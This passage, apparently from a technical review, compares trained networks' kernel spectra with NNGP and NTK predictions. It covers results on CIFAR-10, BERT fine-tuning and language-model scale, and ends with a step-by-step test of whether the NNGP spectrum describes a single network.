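Networks can have similar accuracy to the NNGP even when their spectra match it very poorly. For the fully connected networks, γ = 45,000/2048 ≈ 22, so at least 95% of the eigenvalues of each network's feature Gram matrix are zero, both before and after training. The NNGP matrix has full rank as long as no two images are the same up to scale. Yet the averaged networks' accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the NNGP's. Accuracy is also not enough to determine which kernel a network follows, because the NNGP and the NTK were within about one point of each other for all three architectures.

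Large learning rates and weight decay made even wide networks differ from their NNGPs. The effect was greatest for the flattened convolutional network with the 1/√N scaling used in earlier sections. Tuned training raised its accuracy from 60.7% to 77.5%, 11 points above that of the NNGP.

Lee and colleagues' tests on shifted images gave more direct evidence that some networks had left the kernel regime. At infinite width, a flattened convolutional network gains nothing from sharing filters across positions. A wide network of this kind lost accuracy on shifted images as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly, so it had benefited from the shared filters.

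*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (2020) used the NNGP as a classifier that outputs class probabilities. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the NNGP was more accurate than the equivalent neural network, with 51.8% against 48.7% for the fully connected architecture and 60.9% against 57.6% for the convolutional one. Its probabilities were also considerably better calibrated.

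More recently, Baglioni and colleagues examined where the agreement fails by sampling Bayesian neural networks with 200 neurons per layer on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The NNGP predicted the networks' errors less accurately as depth increased, and with many examples per neuron it was inaccurate even for shallow networks. Across these datasets and a synthetic one, the rescaled kernel from the previous section reduced the mean squared discrepancy by 95% to 99%. It did not predict a sudden drop in training and test errors on CIFAR-10 with six ReLU layers and γ = 2.5. Networks trained by SGD may behave differently from these posterior samples.

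*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London et al., 2025) compared networks with the NTK as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, the test error of a wide residual network fell at about the same rate as the NTK's up to roughly 10,000 examples. On synthetic targets with a simple hidden structure, the networks began to outperform the NTK after about 1000 examples and reached errors orders of magnitude lower. So agreement between a network and the NTK on a small subset of a dataset may disappear with more data.

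### Spectra before and after training

Wang and colleagues extended their synthetic comparison of optimisers to real images. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR images, and compared its NTK spectrum before and after training:

| Optimiser | Test accuracy | NTK spectrum after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 79% | Unchanged |
| SGD | 84% | Heavier tail |
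| Adam | 86.4% | Heavier still |

The order is the same as in the synthetic experiments. However, no new outliers appeared, because this network's NTK already had large outliers before training. Counting outliers, which works well on synthetic Gaussian data, would not have detected the change here.

This experiment supports the proxy only indirectly, because the NTK spectrum can stay the same while the feature spectrum changes, and because the comparison was with the network's own initial kernel, not the NNGP. The gradient-descent run also appears to have stopped at around 80% training accuracy, so its spectrum may have stayed the same partly because training was unfinished.

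Hodgkinson and colleagues trained several standard architectures on 1000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the NTK on the same images. The upper tail of the spectrum stayed fairly close to its initial shape, and they concentrated on the eigenvalues near zero instead. Together with Wang and colleagues' results, this means one should look at both ends of the spectrum. They had to use a small sample because the NTK matrix has a row for every combination of image and class. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1000 classes, the matrix would take up roughly 13 exabytes.

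Wang and colleagues measured the feature spectrum of BERT, a pretrained transformer language model, which they fine-tuned with SGD to classify tweets as positive or negative. Before fine-tuning, the spectrum already had a heavy tail and several outliers, but test accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing. One pass over the data raised accuracy to 81.9%, and twelve passes raised it to 84.4%.

The largest eigenvalue fell and then rose, and the bulk shrank and then spread out again. Meanwhile, the top eigenvector became more aligned with the labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model unlearned some of its pretrained features and then learned new ones. Most of the gain in accuracy came while the spectrum was shrinking, so the eigenvalues alone would have been misleading.

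The NNGP is also the wrong baseline for fine-tuning. It describes BERT with random weights, so any difference between its spectrum and the fine-tuned model's would mostly reflect pretraining. The pretrained model's kernel is a better baseline. Malladi and colleagues found in 2022 that regression with the NTK of a pretrained language model tracks the results of fine-tuning on some tasks.

### Language models on the γ scale

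Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights but only 7168 features in its last hidden layer. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token at every position, so each token counts as an example, and γ is about 2.2 billion. Even if each sequence of 4096 tokens counted as a single example, γ would be about 530,000.

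The model's many weights do not change this. A transformer's weight count grows with its depth and with the square of its width, and Kimi K2 also has hundreds of parallel sub-networks in most layers, of which each token uses only a few. These extra weights do not add features to the last layer. To reach γ = 1, that layer would need 15.5 trillion neurons, and one square weight matrix of that width would contain 2.4 × 10²⁶ weights. Kimi K2 is also not overparameterised in the usual sense, since it has about 15 training tokens per weight.

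The feature Gram matrix of the training tokens can have at most 7168 non-zero eigenvalues out of 15.5 trillion, so no full-rank kernel can match the bulk of its spectrum.

The spectrum can also be measured on a small set of probe inputs. With 500 probes, γ is 0.07, and all 500 eigenvalues can be non-zero. Finite width would only moderately distort the spectrum of features from a random fully connected network of the same width. But this γ describes only how well random features estimate the kernel on those 500 inputs. All 15.5 trillion tokens have shaped the trained weights, so a small γ on the probes is no reason to expect trained features to resemble random ones. The randomness of a transformer's attention scores adds further error.

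Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found a way to study the spectrum of a language model without building a kernel matrix. They define the spectral position as

spectral position = Σ (share of the loss gradient along eigenvector i) × (λᵢ / sum of all eigenvalues)

Here the λᵢ are the current eigenvalues of the NTK, and the loss gradient is taken with respect to the network's outputs. In the three-input example from the first section, the NTK eigenvalues are 6, 4.5 and 1.5. The spectral position is 0.5 if all the remaining error lies along the top eigenvector, and 0.125 if it lies along the last one. A low value means the network is learning along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

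The sum equals the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, divided by two other squared gradient lengths. All three lengths come from ordinary gradient computations, and measuring them throughout training less than doubled the total computation.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained small models with the Llama 2 architecture on short stories. The spectral position fell during training and reached lower values in larger models, so the larger models were learning from eigenvalues too weak for the smaller ones to use. In models that could change their features, gradients grew as the spectral position fell, which kept learning going. Gradients could not grow this way in models with frozen features, and their progress stalled. A fixed kernel such as the NNGP would therefore underestimate how quickly a language model learns the patterns with small eigenvalues.

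### Kernels from trained networks

If training has changed the features, one alternative to the NNGP is a kernel taken from the trained network, usually the NTK computed with the final weights.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta, 2026) tests this on a network that predicts, from chemical composition alone, the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The network's mean error was 2.11 K, compared with 2.24 K for regression with the trained NTK and 21.7 K for regression with the initial NTK.

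The last figure probably exaggerates what training contributed. The mean temperature in the data was 17.5 K, so predicting zero for every material would have given a mean error of about 17.5 K. Any kernel's predictions approach zero as the ridge grows, so a better choice of ridge should have improved the initial kernel's result.

The trained kernel's spectrum was highly concentrated. Fewer than ten eigenvalues were between a million and a billion, and two coordinates captured 92% of the variation in a map of the materials. The kernel placed related materials close together even when they had no elements in common, such as CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂. Electrons in these two materials behave in similarly unusual ways, although the training data did not describe this behaviour.

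*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation of why trained NTKs predict so well. Late in training the NTK barely changes, so further training acts like kernel regression on the network's remaining errors. This does not explain why the kernel also works when one discards the network's output and fits the original labels from scratch. In the paper's experiments, fitting the labels from scratch usually did better than using the kernel to correct the network's errors.

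They also trained the kernel directly, using an estimate of its test error that requires only training data:

estimated test error = training error / (average of σ²/(λ + σ²))²

The denominator is the square of the average fraction of a label pattern that the ridge leaves unfitted. If this fraction is 0.2 and the training error is 0.01, the estimated test error is 0.25. Schwab and colleagues adjusted the network's weights to minimise this estimate, then used only the resulting NTK. On a synthetic task with 1000 examples, this kernel had the lowest error, followed by the NTK of a normally trained network and then the network itself. It also did best on MNIST digits and on particle-physics data. These comparisons favour the kernels somewhat, since they use the best ridge for each kernel.

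The trained NTK can also help find features inside a model. Experiments from 2025 tested this on toy models with known features. In one, a small network compressed 50 features into fewer dimensions. The NTK's sorted eigenvalues dropped sharply twice. The number of eigenvalues before the first drop matched the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the number before the second matched the full 50. The leading eigenvectors lined up with the features after a suitable rescaling.

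Another toy model added two numbers modulo 29 using sine and cosine waves. Its NTK spectrum had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues. One group existed before training and corresponded to waves in each of the two inputs. The other appeared around the time the model suddenly began to generalise, and corresponded to waves in their sum and difference. The initial kernel therefore contained some of the features the model would use, but not those needed to solve the task. These experiments do not show whether the method works on large language models.

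*Gaussian process surrogate models for neural networks* (2022) fits a Gaussian process kernel to the observed behaviour of networks, ignoring their internals. The fitted kernels reproduced the networks' bias towards low frequencies, revealed pathological behaviour in deep networks, and helped predict how well networks generalise.

All these kernels require a trained network or examples of its behaviour, so unlike the NNGP they can describe training only after the fact.

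### A test for a single network

The results in this and earlier sections suggest a procedure for testing whether the NNGP spectrum describes a particular network.

1. **Choose probe inputs.** Take a few hundred inputs that the network did not see in training, from the same source as the training data, and fewer than the width of the last hidden layer. For a width of 2000, 500 probes give γ = 0.25.

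2. **Compute the NNGP kernel.** Use the network's actual depth, activation function and initial weight and bias variances. If no formula exists, average the feature Gram matrices of many random networks with the same architecture. For one hidden layer, 100 networks of 1000 neurons give as good an estimate as one network of 100,000. In deeper networks the average still contains some effects of the finite earlier layers. Double precision is safer, since Lee and colleagues found that pooled convolutional kernels fail in single precision at around 10,000 images.

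3. **Correct for finite width.** Apply the Marchenko–Pastur map, or Fan and Wang's recursion if every layer is finite, and compare the result with the untrained network's spectrum. Twenty or so fresh initialisations will show how much this spectrum varies by chance.

4. **Compare the bulk before and after training.** Divide each Gram matrix by its average eigenvalue first, so that a simple rescaling does not look like a change in shape. Record the scaling factor separately.

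5. **Compare the outliers.** List the eigenvalues that lie apart from the bulk before and after training, including any that have disappeared into it.

6. **Compare the leading eigenvectors.** Take the top k eigenvectors from before and after training, add up the squared inner products between the two sets, and divide by k. The result is 1 if they span the same space and about k/n if they are unrelated. Individual eigenvectors in the bulk are too unstable to compare.

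7. **Measure the alignment with the labels.** Wang and colleagues use kernel-target alignment, which is yᵀKy divided by the squared length of y and by the Frobenius norm of K. It is 1 if K is proportional to yyᵀ.

Subtracting the mean of each feature and of the labels helps with the last step. For the 100 orthogonal inputs and the ReLU kernel of earlier sections, with half of the labels 1 and half −1, the alignment is only 0.02 because the large eigenvalue of the constant pattern dominates the norm. Subtracting the means raises it to 0.10. If training then raised the eigenvalue along the labels tenfold and changed nothing else, the alignment would rise to 0.71.

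Mismatches at different steps have different causes:

| Finding | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The untrained spectrum differs from the corrected NNGP spectrum | The kernel has the wrong variances, the inputs share a large component, the network is too deep for its width, or the architecture has no Gaussian limit |
| Training changes only the scale | The kernel's shape is still usable, but the predicted learning speeds are off by a constant factor |
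| A new outlier is aligned with the labels | The network has learned one or a few directions that matter for the task |
| A new outlier is not aligned with the labels | The network has picked up other structure in the inputs, or training was unstable |
| The bulk has a heavier tail | Many directions have changed, which may or may not help |
| More eigenvalues are near zero | Neurons have become inactive, or the features have collapsed onto fewer directions |
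| The eigenvalues match but the leading eigenvectors do not | The features favour different label patterns, so the NNGP will give the wrong test error |

A mismatch after training shows that the features have changed, but the new features may be no better than the old ones. Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning (how much the kernel changes) from its quality (how much it lowers the test error). They measure quality as the test error of regression with the infinite-width NTK minus the test error of the network.

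One study trained networks on both correct and randomly shuffled labels to show that the change in the NTK may not reflect the quality of what a network learns. No network can generalise from shuffled labels, so a measure of quality should distinguish the two cases. The change in the NTK failed to distinguish them for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did so on one synthetic task, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference while hardly affecting the test error.

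The feature spectrum did no better at distinguishing correct labels from shuffled ones. Göring and colleagues counted how many leading eigenfunctions of the trained feature kernel were needed to account for 95% of the network's output. This count did not separate the two, either for a residual network on CIFAR-10 or on the synthetic task, and the spectra also looked similar.

The probes should be inputs that the network has not seen, because a network that memorises shuffled labels can align its features with those labels on the training inputs but not on new ones. Judging quality also requires comparing the network's error on the probes with that of NNGP kernel regression, using the same training set and a well-chosen ridge.
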